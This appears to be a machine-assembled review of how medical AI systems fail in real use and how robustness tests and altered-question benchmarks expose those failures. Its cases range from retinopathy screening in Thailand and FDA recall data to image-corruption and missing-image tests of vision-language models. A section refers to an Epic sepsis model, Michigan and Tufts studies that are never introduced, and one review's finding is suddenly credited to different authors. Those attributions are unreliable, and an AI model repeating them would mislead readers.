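Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes to look for diabetic retinopathy and sent the images to a specialist, whose answer could take ten weeks. Google Health developed a system that could answer in under ten minutes, with a reported accuracy above 90%. Google's researchers had already tested it on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. It missed fewer cases needing referral than human graders did, but raised slightly more false alarms. This was a good external validation by the usual standards, with patients from the country where clinics would use the system.

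Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then watched and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. The main problem was that the system often gave no result. Its designers had programmed it to reject poor images to avoid unreliable results, and nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 MIT Technology Review article, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added delays, and one nurse said her clinic screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

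The earlier test included only images good enough to grade, so it could not have revealed this problem. If the system rejects 21 of 100 photographs and is right on 95% of the rest, its reported accuracy is 95%, but it gives a correct answer for only about 75 of the 100.

In response, the researchers had eye specialists review rejected images alongside the patient's records, so that patients no longer received an automatic referral, Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The system also helped some clinics, where nurses could refer a patient as soon as they had a positive result.

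The system seems to have been about as accurate as promised on the images it did grade. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in the same national programme. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy. It detected 91.4% of cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work, and had almost identical specificity. The difficulties in the clinics therefore came more from image quality, connections and referral rules than from wrong diagnoses.

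Testers could plausibly have predicted the rejections with a corruption test, darkening and blurring good photographs by known amounts and recording how many the system refused to grade. This is an inference, and it assumes someone had first measured the light in the clinics. No test on images would have revealed the slow internet or the burden on a patient of another day off work. Observing two or three clinics for a few days might have revealed both.

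### Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Cues such as chest drains or the hospital where the image was taken can mislead an X-ray model. The best-known evidence for this comes from research models tested on stored images, not from models in clinical use.

John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia using X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York. The network's AUC was 0.931 on other X-rays from these two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

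About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH ones. The hospital was therefore a strong clue to the diagnosis, and a network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. To see why this can score so well, suppose each hospital supplies 1,000 X-rays, with 340 cases of pneumonia at the first and 10 at the second. A model that labels every X-ray from the first hospital as pneumonia, and every one from the second as clear, detects 340 of the 350 cases (97%) and correctly rules out pneumonia in 990 of the 1,650 X-rays without it (60%). Because the model gives only two different scores, its AUC is the average of these two rates, or about 0.79.

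The team also tested the explanation by choosing images so that the two hospitals had either equal rates of pneumonia or rates that differed tenfold. With the tenfold difference, the AUC rose on familiar hospitals but not on Indiana. A developer looking only at the ordinary test score would have preferred the model with the worse training data.

Many COVID-19 datasets had this flaw because researchers often took images of infected patients from one collection and images of other patients from another. Alex DeGrave and colleagues (2021) found that models trained on such data relied partly on text markers at the edge of the image and on how patients were positioned. The models did much worse on images from other hospitals. The researchers also warned that external validation can miss a shortcut if the new hospital's images contain the same misleading cue.

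A review by Michael Roberts and colleagues (2021) suggests that such flaws were common. They searched papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020 for models that detect COVID-19 or predict its course from chest images. After screening for quality, they examined 62 papers and concluded that none of the models was fit for clinical use. Bielick and colleagues attribute this largely to mismatches between training and test data and to a lack of testing on new patients. Some of the papers compared adult COVID-19 patients with children aged one to five who had pneumonia, so a model could score well by telling children from adults.

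The review covered published models and does not show how many ever reached patients, so it is better evidence of weak testing in research than of harm in hospitals. The finding also dates from the first year of the pandemic, when teams were working quickly with whatever images they could get.

Two simple checks might have exposed many of these shortcuts, although this too is an inference. Developers could have trained a second network to guess the source of each image, as Zech and colleagues did. If that network succeeds and disease rates differ between sources, the diagnostic model's test score is suspect. Developers could also have blacked out the lungs and run the diagnostic model again. A pneumonia detector that still performs well must be using something other than the lungs. Simulation might go further by imaging the same digital patient on different scanners.

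### Recalls and adverse-event reports

US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records come closer than studies of single models to showing how often medical AI fails across the market. Most AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require a prospective test on patients.

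Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, traced 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within 458 days of authorisation. Thirteen of the recalled devices had a publicly reported clinical performance study.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
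|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| Not done | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Companies recalled devices without a reported study at about three times the rate of devices with one, but much of the gap may have other causes. They recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of those that were software alone, and a hardware fault can lead to a recall even if the AI works. After adjustment for this and other differences, devices with missing study information had an estimated 1.39 times the recall rate of those with a study. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. The paper's conclusion that missing information was associated with more recalls matches its best estimate, but is worded more strongly than the evidence supports.

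An earlier study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), found a stronger link between recalls and a lack of reported validation. It counted 182 recall events affecting 60 of 950 devices. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The researchers adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for whether the device included hardware, which was the strongest factor in the analysis by Ren and colleagues. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that hurried launches could explain this, but large companies may also sell more units and have more staff looking for faults.

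Of the 182 recall events, 109 involved errors of diagnosis or measurement, and 43% occurred within a year of clearance. These early faults were probably present at launch, and external validation might have caught some of the diagnostic ones. This is an inference from broad categories, because neither study identifies which test would have prevented each recall. Ren and colleagues found that the most frequently reported problem with recalled devices was how people used them, which testing the software alone would probably miss.

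Even when a device has a reported study, the evidence is often weak. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found that most of the studies behind authorised devices used existing data, and only 2% involved randomised trials. Less than a third reported results by sex, and only a quarter by age group.

Adverse-event reports, which manufacturers, hospitals and others send to the FDA, should in principle reveal harm more directly than recalls do. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked AI devices to 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023. Two product categories, a system for identifying microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. The researchers write that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports. This is hard to reconcile with their table,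 where the four largest product categories account for 82%. Either way, the database contains almost nothing about most AI devices.

About 91% of the reports described a malfunction and 9% an injury. Two recorded a death, but the text of neither report indicated that the device had caused it. Every report lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked the date, and 73% lacked information on whether the reporter was a health professional. In a separate set of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 16% described actual harm. This percentage does not measure the share of patients who were harmed.

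### What the records leave out

The FDA's database does not record how many times people used a device, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. The glucose monitor's 275 reports would mean a reported problem in about 1 in 36,000 readings if they came from 10 million readings, but about 1 in 36 if they came from 10,000. Babic and colleagues add that a high count may simply mean that a manufacturer is conscientious about reporting.

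Studies that review a defined set of cases avoid this problem. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe one from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya that used a language model. Reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, the model's advice fully removed an existing risk. These counts still do not show how many patients were harmed, and a later randomised trial found no significant difference in treatment failure.

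Missed diagnoses are especially likely to go unreported. Staff usually discover a false alarm when they examine the patient, but a missed case looks like a normal result until the patient gets worse. Even then, the doctor who finds the disease may not know that software read the first scan. Adverse-event data therefore probably undercount missed diagnoses, the errors that matter most in screening and triage.

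The published studies are a selective sample too. Much of the evidence on the Epic model comes from Michigan, which has the researchers and the data to test it. A small hospital may never discover that its model performs badly, and these missing failures make medical AI look safer than it is. It can also look worse than it is, because a hospital that finds its model working well has little reason to write a paper about it. The published cases therefore cannot be used to calculate an overall failure rate.

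Live use can also distort the data used to evaluate a model. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient may then meet the study's definition of sepsis, and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version was introduced. Tufts avoided this problem by hiding the scores from staff.

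All of this evidence comes after patients have been exposed to the AI, and hospitals can be slow to act on it. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original sepsis model.

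## Tests that degrade medical images in controlled ways

Corruption tests, such as the one that might have predicted that eye photographs would be rejected in Thailand, take little work because they reuse the images and reference answers of a static benchmark.

### How a corruption test works

The tester first measures the model's accuracy on the original images. The tester then chooses a type of damage, such as noise, blur, motion, altered contrast or file compression, and writes a program that applies it at several levels of severity. The model is run on every damaged copy, and its accuracy at each level is compared with its accuracy on the originals. Because the patients are the same, any fall in accuracy comes from the damage. At the highest levels, though, the damage may hide the disease from doctors too.

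Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the format that many later tests follow. They applied 15 types of damage, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs. With five levels of severity for each type, this gave 75 damaged versions of the test set, together called ImageNet-C. Some types are harder than others, so they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network:

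- Corruption error for one type = (sum of the model's error rates at severities 1 to 5) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at severities 1 to 5)
- Mean corruption error = the average of the 15 corruption errors

A lower figure is better, and AlexNet scores 100%. Here is an invented example with one type of damage:

| Error rate | Clean | Blur 1 | Blur 2 | Blur 3 | Blur 4 | Blur 5 | Sum over blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
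| AlexNet | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 350 |
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 45% | 65% | 85% | 245 |
| Model B | 14% | 18% | 24% | 33% | 45% | 55% | 175 |

Model A makes fewer errors on clean images, but its corruption error is 245/350 = 70%, compared with 175/350 = 50% for Model B. The relative corruption error subtracts the clean error rate at each severity, so it counts only the errors that the corruption adds. It is (245 − 50)/(350 − 200) = 130% for Model A and (175 − 70)/(350 − 200) = 70% for Model B, so blur reduced Model A's accuracy more than AlexNet's.

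Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same kind of swap between real networks. VGG-19 had a lower clean error rate than ResNet-18 (27.6% against 30.2%) but a higher mean corruption error (88.9% against 84.7%). Pixelation accounted for about a third of the gap in corruption error. They also found that relative corruption error had hardly improved since AlexNet, although the clean error rate had fallen from AlexNet's 43.5% to 23.9% for the best network they listed.

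The mean gives every type of damage the same weight, however often it occurs. A clinic whose main problem is patients moving during scans should therefore look at the score for motion, because the mean could hide a weakness there.

### Medical versions

In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) adapted the method to 12 MedMNIST datasets covering nine kinds of imaging, using the larger 224-by-224-pixel images. They chose the damage for each dataset from faults known to occur in that kind of imaging. Tissue slides got air bubbles and stain deposits, skin photographs got dark corners and overlaid characters, and X-rays got several kinds of noise. They measured balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across classes, so that a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

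| Network | Clean images | Corrupted images | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 |
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 |

VGG16 scored 1.6 points higher than ViT-B/16 on clean images but 6.1 points lower on corrupted ones, so a buyer choosing between them by clean score would pick the less robust network. ResNet50 did worse than AlexNet on the corrupted medical images, although it had done much better on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted everyday photographs. A network's robustness on everyday photographs is therefore a poor guide to its robustness on medical images.

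Developers can also train on damaged images, which makes the test easier to pass. When Di Salvo and colleagues trained a network on the same types of damage they later tested, its average AUC on corrupted images rose by 0.092. On categories of damage left out of training, the gain was only 0.040, about the same as from a general-purpose method (0.039). More than half of the gain depended on training on the same kind of damage. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's corruptions. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) has the same rule for its 175 corrupted test sets.

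Severity levels are hard to compare between types of damage. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which used everyday images, a mild blur like that of frosted glass lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points across nine models, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Medical researchers have tried two ways to make the levels less arbitrary. In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) adjusted each type of damage until the image reached a set value of structural similarity, a measure of how closely it resembles the original. In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked three radiologists to mark the point up to which the signs of disease were intact and the point at which diagnosis was hard but still possible. The radiologists' levels are more useful in medicine, because a model that fails at them is failing on images a doctor could still read.

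Both studies tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Cui and colleagues used 40 types of damage, 28 of them specific to one kind of medical imaging. Gemini-2.5-flash had the highest accuracy of five models on undamaged images, 67.0%, but fell 36.1 points to about 31% on damaged ones. GPT-4o-mini fell from 50.0% to about 44%. The Gemini figure needs some caution because Cui and colleagues also put the largest average loss from any single type of damage at about 8 points, which is hard to reconcile with a 36-point loss unless that average leaves Gemini out.

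The effect of image damage also depended on the task. When MedGemma had to mark where something was in an image, its success rate fell from 65.4% to 22.3%, and file compression did the most harm. In a separate test of models that outline organs and tumours, 9 of the 15 most harmful types of damage (60%) were specific to medical imaging. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that general tests underestimate the risk. This is weak support, because such types made up 70% of their full list, although the outlining tests used only some of that list.

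Liu and colleagues tested 40 models, including GPT-5.1, on 24,894 questions. They asked each question several times and used agreement between the answers as a measure of confidence. With four options, a model that always picks the same one scores 1, and a model that splits evenly between two scores 0.5. Accuracy fell as the images got worse, but agreement stayed high, widening the gap between them. This is worrying for any hospital that plans to send only uncertain cases to a doctor. However, agreement is not the probability that an answer is right. A model that answers "normal" to every blurred image would score 1, so the widening of the gap is more informative than its size.

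A model should decline to answer when an image is too damaged to interpret. *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* (Cheng, Ong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on such images and on mildly damaged ones. On average, the models flagged only 19% of the uninterpretable brain MRI scans, 13% of the retinal scans and 12% of the chest X-rays. The wording of the request made a large difference. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 63% of very noisy brain scans when it could answer freely, but 5% when it had to reply with a category such as "diseased" or "normal". A developer who allows only those two answers may therefore prevent the model from flagging images it would otherwise flag.

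Some mild damage improved accuracy. Cropping brain scans raised the same model's accuracy by 13%, probably because it removed empty background. Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested in these three studies, so the scores are better evidence of what such tests can find than of how well current systems perform.

### A lung nodule detector on thicker CT slices

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) varied settings that hospitals choose for CT scans. It used 21 chest scans from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection, with 126 lung nodules that at least three of four radiologists had marked. The detector was a freely available network already trained on another public set, LUNA16. A nodule counted as found if the detector marked a point within 15 mm of it with a confidence of at least 0.5.

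Soliman simulated lower radiation doses by adding random noise, because CT images made with fewer X-rays are noisier. The noise is proportional to 1/√(dose), so half the dose gives 1.41 times the noise and a quarter gives twice the noise. He simulated thicker slices by averaging neighbouring ones.

| Condition | Nodules found, of 126 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Original scan | 57 | 45.2% |
| Half dose | 53 | 42.1% |
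| Quarter dose | 52 | 41.3% |
| 3 mm slices | 52 | 41.3% |
| 5 mm slices | 33 | 26.2% |

Thick slices probably did more harm than added noise because they mix a nodule with the lung around it, which lowers its contrast. A nodule 4 mm deep keeps at most 80% of its contrast in a 5 mm slice, and if it is split evenly between two slices, it keeps 40% in each. Noise is as likely to brighten a point as to darken it, so it leaves the nodule's average brightness unchanged.

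Tests based on scanner physics are also easier to act on. A poor score on 5 mm slices suggests that a hospital should give the model thinner ones, whereas "blur, severity 3" matches no scanner setting. Researchers can also check a physical simulation against real scans. Posselt, Avci and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation of acquisition shifts in T2 weighted fluid-attenuated inversion recovery magnetic resonance*, calculated how MRI images would change with the scan settings and validated the results against real scans. *Simulating rigid head motion artifacts on brain magnitude MRI data* compares simulated head movement with scans of people who moved. The random movements in TorchIO, a widely used program, were a poor match until the researchers specified the direction and timing of each movement and how the scanner had collected the data. Cheng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used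 TorchIO, so some of their simulated motion may differ from patients' real motion.

Some faults come from processing errors rather than scanner physics. *Simulated MRI Artifacts* describes tests of a brain tumour model with four scanner faults and three processing errors. Two of the processing errors, giving the software mislabelled or misaligned scans, were among the most harmful.

Soliman's sample is large enough to support the finding about 5 mm slices, but little else. Suppose the thick slices made the model miss 34 nodules it had found before and find 10 it had missed, a net loss of 24. A sign test of whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain gives p < 0.001. At a quarter of the dose, the net loss was five, which would give p = 0.06 even if the model found no new nodules. These calculations treat the nodules as independent, but the nodules come from only 21 patients,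 one of whom had 10, so the real uncertainty is greater.

The study therefore can't show that a lower dose is harmless. It also doesn't establish Soliman's broader conclusion that slice thickness limits detection more fundamentally than noise, because which one does more harm depends on how thick the slices are and how much noise is added. Cutting the dose to a tenth might have done more harm than using 5 mm slices. He acknowledges that his added noise lacks the texture of real low-dose noise, which depends on the scanner and how it reconstructs the image.

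The low starting score of 45.2% is a further problem. LUNA16 is a selection of LIDC-IDRI scans, so the model had probably trained on some of the same patients, yet Soliman treats LIDC-IDRI as external data and the score as typical of a model in a new setting. Missing more than half the nodules in such familiar data suggests a fault in how the scans were prepared or the results matched. In one patient, the model's confident detections were all in the wrong places, which would fit that explanation. The study also doesn't report false alarms, so a hospital could not use it to choose a threshold.

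### Choosing the tests from a specification

Soliman picked settings that differ between hospitals, but other testers often use whatever types of image degradation their software provides. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should first write down what a model must withstand in its task. Each entry in this specification should link a cause of degradation, such as a scanner artefact, to the performance measure that should be protected from it.

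Their example for a model that drafts MRI reports includes scanners from the four largest manufacturers, differences in contrast and resolution, common artefacts, and requests about images that are not MRI scans. The model may refuse if the image is too poor. Their example for a pharmacy chatbot includes misspelled requests, a type of change used in perturbation tests.

Xian and colleagues contrast this with tests that allow any change up to a mathematical limit, such as a maximum total difference in pixel values. Such limits can support formal guarantees, but many of the altered images would never come from a scanner. Testing likely problems first also takes fewer resources.

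They examined just over 50 biomedical foundation models to see how developers currently test robustness. About 31% of the models had no robustness test. The most common evidence of robustness, reported for 33%, was similar performance on several datasets, which is weak evidence if nobody knows how the datasets differ. Only 9.8% had a test on data from external sites, 5.9% on deliberately shifted data and 3.9% on synthetic data. The 3.9% is probably just two models.

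The proposal is sensible, but Xian and colleagues did not test whether models that meet a specification fail less often in use. Their examples also lack pass marks. For instance, a specification for a nodule detector might require it to find 90% of nodules above 6 mm on slices up to 3 mm thick, and to reject scans with thicker slices. Even a precise specification covers only the problems its writers thought of, and few would have listed a chest drain as a threat to a pneumothorax detector.

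### Does robustness to simulated damage carry over to real changes?

A new hospital differs from the old one in more than image quality, so a model that tolerates blur and noise may still fail there. The best-known evidence for this comes from everyday photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 models under 213 conditions. More accurate models usually do better on new data too, so the researchers measured "effective robustness", a model's accuracy on new data minus the accuracy expected from its score on familiar data. If models that score 90% on familiar data typically score 80% on new data, a model that scores 90% on familiar data and 83% on new data has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

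They then compared effective robustness on corrupted images with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set. The correlation was 0.24, so one accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur predicted performance on new datasets better than most other corruptions did, but training on them did not make models substantially more robust to those datasets.

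Later studies outside medicine are more favourable. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports a very strong correlation between performance on simulated damage and on ACDC, a set of street scenes photographed in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Part of that correlation may arise because better models do better on both, an effect that Taori and colleagues' measure removes. But the type of shift probably also matters. Simulated fog has an obvious counterpart in ACDC, whereas ImageNetV2 contains new photographs that are not especially blurred or noisy. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) supports this explanation, finding that robustness to simulated blur predicts robustness to real blur well, and that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others.

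There is less evidence from medical images. In *SURE-VQA*, Kahl, Erkan and colleagues (2024) adapted a vision-language model to medical images, then tested it on degraded images and on types of images and questions left out of its training. On questions with fixed answer options, the model kept 94% of its accuracy under medium blur, noise and brightness changes, and 87% under strong ones. It kept only 75% when trained on CT and MRI and tested on X-rays, and 61% when trained without questions about organ size and tested on them. On open questions about organ size, however, it kept 97%.

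These are severe shifts, since few hospitals would use a CT and MRI model on X-rays. In another of their experiments, a model trained on chest X-rays of men did just as well on women. Real changes can therefore do more or less harm than simulated damage, so the drop in a corruption test does not predict the drop at the next hospital.

Cheng and colleagues, however, also tested their models on eye photographs with real defects, and most lost accuracy, as they had on artificially damaged images. MedGemma's accuracy on the eye photographs fell by 41%. The comparison is loose because the artificial damage was applied to other kinds of image, and the real test had only 100 good photographs and 100 poor but readable ones. Still, the results suggest that a model that fails on realistic simulated damage is likely to have trouble when that damage occurs in practice. Passing such a test is much weaker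 evidence that a model will work at a new hospital.

A new scanner is a harder case because it changes many properties of the image at once. In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) used 460 MRI examinations from three scanners to study models that grade liver scarring. They trained the models on two scanners and tested them on the third. They measured the share of patient pairs with different grades that a model ranked correctly, where guessing gives 0.5. The standard model scored 0.646. When they added simulated scanner differences to its training images, including blur, noise and uneven brightness, it scored 0.609 (p = 0.057). The simulated differences therefore did not improve the model's performance on a new scanner, at least in this small dataset.

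Their work also uncovered a real processing error, which had left the cropped liver region empty in 115 examinations. On two scanners, most of the affected patients had cirrhosis, the most severe scarring, so one model could learn to treat an empty image as a sign of cirrhosis. On the third scanner, none of the affected patients had cirrhosis. The model's AUC for cirrhosis on that scanner was 0.726 when the training data came from all three scanners, and 0.171 when the third was left out.

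Pritha and colleagues deliberately damaged one scanner's data in 24 ways. The overall score never changed by more than 0.013 when that scanner also contributed training data, but fell by as much as 0.090 when it did not. To reveal such faults, testers should therefore keep the damaged data, and preferably all data from that scanner, out of training.

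## Tests that alter the questions put to medical language models

Testers can alter the written question given to a medical language model by rewording the case, removing its image or changing the answer options. Blurring an X-ray doesn't change what is wrong with the patient, but some of these alterations change the correct response. Depending on the alteration, the model should give the same answer, give a different one or decline to answer.

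### Questions without their images

In a 2025 preprint, Gu and colleagues reported perturbation tests on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models. Nature Medicine published the study in June 2026, but the figures below come from the preprint. The questions were multiple-choice teaching cases with images, 1,141 from JAMA and 743 from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). The models answered each question with its image and again from the text alone. The researchers also selected 175 NEJM questions that they judged impossible to answer without the image. Guessing would give an accuracy of 20% on these.

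| Model | JAMA, with image | JAMA, text only | NEJM, with image | NEJM, text only | 175 image-dependent questions, with image | The same 175, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% | 80.9% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% | 74.9% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% | 82.7% | 80.9% | 67.0% | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 78.4% | 75.9% | 66.5% | 58.9% | 33.7% |
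| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 37.3% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-5 lost less than 4 points on the JAMA questions. The small drop reflects the questions more than the model, because clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the study judged JAMA's questions to be mostly answerable from the text. A high JAMA score is therefore weak evidence that a model can read images.

The 175 image-dependent questions are harder to explain away. Without the image, GPT-5 answered 66 of them correctly, when guessing would have given about 35. Suppose it knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest:

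- 0.377 = k + (1 − k) × 0.2
- k = 0.177 / 0.8 ≈ 0.22

The model scored as if it had known 22% of the answers. It may have used cues in the wording of the question or the options, or the questions may have been in its training data.

GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy in the table, 3.4%, which is below chance, because it often refused to answer when the image was missing. In a clinic, refusing to interpret a missing scan would be the right response, so accuracy alone can't show which model handled the missing image best. Testers need to count refusals separately.

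Newer models also keep much of their accuracy without images. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used questions from six collections, including the two journals' cases. In that study, 13 configurations of open models averaged 62.6% with the full question, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. In *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.6 did better on one set of lung CT questions with a blank image (73%) than with the real scan (56%). GPT-5.2 did use the images in the same benchmark's liver MRI questions, since its accuracy fell by 12 to 16 points without them.

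The loss was larger in *OpenMedReason* (2026). Blank images lowered Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 72.0% to 54.9%, and the score for its written reasoning fell further, from 70.5 to 41.0. Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer may therefore better detect when a model is not using the image.

Lucky guesses can make some figures of this kind sound worse than they are. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5, on 4,751 questions, not all of them medical. At least one model was right without the image on 46% of the questions, but a good deal of that could be luck. If five people guessed independently on questions with four options, at least one of them would be right on 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%, of the questions. The comparison is rough because some questions were not multiple choice and the models could decline to answer.

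A model can also keep many correct answers by giving the same answer every time. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaced every chest X-ray with a photograph of a cat and asked whether particular findings were present. Several models said "no" whenever they answered, and so kept between 25.1% and 41.3% of their correct answers. Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 87.1%. With no image, it kept 86.0% while answering "yes" to only 1.6% of the questions, so most of its correct answers on real X-rays must also have been "no". Gemma-4-26B did better and answered 1,562 of the cat photographs with "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

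Comparing total scores can also hide how much a model uses the image. *JMed48k* (2026) compares each model's answers to 2,579 Japanese licensing questions with and without their images, question by question. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right both ways, 15 only with the image, 10 only without it and 15 neither way. Removing the images lowers its accuracy only from 75% to 70%, even though the outcome changes on 25 questions.

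The wording of the request can also affect a model's score. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on questions without images, using two prompts. One didn't mention that the image was missing, and the other said so and asked for a best guess. On the medical benchmarks, the model scored as well or better with the first prompt. The paper attributes this to the model exploiting hidden patterns in the questions only when it proceeds as if it had the image. Another possible explanation is that an instruction to guess makes a model answer less carefully.

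A scan that fails to upload is a risk for a hospital because the model may still give a confident answer, and its explanation may not reveal that the scan is missing. Gu and colleagues found that even when models were given the images, some correct answers came with descriptions of features that weren't there.

### Different answer options

The order of the answer options should not affect a model's accuracy. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options on the 175 image-dependent questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 32.0%. They saw this as a sign that the model had relied on the position of the answer. The evidence is thin, because the fall amounts to ten questions. With the image, GPT-5 got eight more questions right after the shuffle, although shuffling should not make a model better at medicine. Other models seem more sensitive to order. *Is There Knowledge Left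 to Extract?* (2026) reports that small changes such as reversing the options could move medical vision-language models' scores by up to 20 points.

Replacing the wrong options, or distractors, had a much larger effect. Gu and colleagues replaced between one and four of them with plausible alternatives and left the question, image and correct answer alone. GPT-5's results were:

| Distractors replaced | Text only | With image |
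|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Without the image, accuracy fell to exactly what guessing would give, so much of GPT-5's apparent knowledge depended on the original set of options. With the image, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, probably because the new distractors were easier to rule out by looking. This shows that GPT-5 did use the images, and that the benchmark score depends heavily on how the wrong answers were chosen, since the patients and the correct diagnoses stayed the same.

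Wang and colleagues identified some of the cues in answer options. Exam writers often make the correct option longer and more specific than the others, or give away a wrong one with words such as "always" and "never". The researchers edited the options to remove one kind of cue at a time, then ran each original and edited question 20 times per model. Removing differences in length lowered accuracy by 6.6 points across 306 questions. Removing absolute or conspicuous wording lowered it by 3.5 points across 101 questions.

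The researchers also tracked which wrong answers the models moved to, because an edit might just make a question harder. After the length edits, models chose the edited distractors 9.5 points more often and the untouched ones 2.9 points less often. A general increase in difficulty would have spread the errors more evenly, so this is good evidence that the models had used length as a cue, although the effect is too small to account for most of their accuracy.

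They also assembled 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts, on which models scored 5.2% when given only the text. That is well below what guessing would normally give, probably because the researchers selected questions partly for their dependence on the image. The low score therefore doesn't mean the models had stopped using shortcuts.

### A different image

In their last test with altered inputs, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that supported a previously wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. The researchers took these drops to mean that the stronger models had learned to associate particular images with particular answers.

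Another possible explanation is that the new image contradicted the text, which described the original patient and may still have pointed to the original diagnosis. A doctor might hesitate too. It would help to know how often the models kept the original answer and how often they chose a third option. GPT-5's accuracy of 51.7% was still well above chance, so it must have taken the new image into account in many cases.

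### Benchmark contamination

Benchmark contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out, and its score overstates how well it would do with new patients. The risk is especially high for public questions. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports a check of some of its 298 radiology questions, in which a search engine could retrieve several word for word or nearly so.

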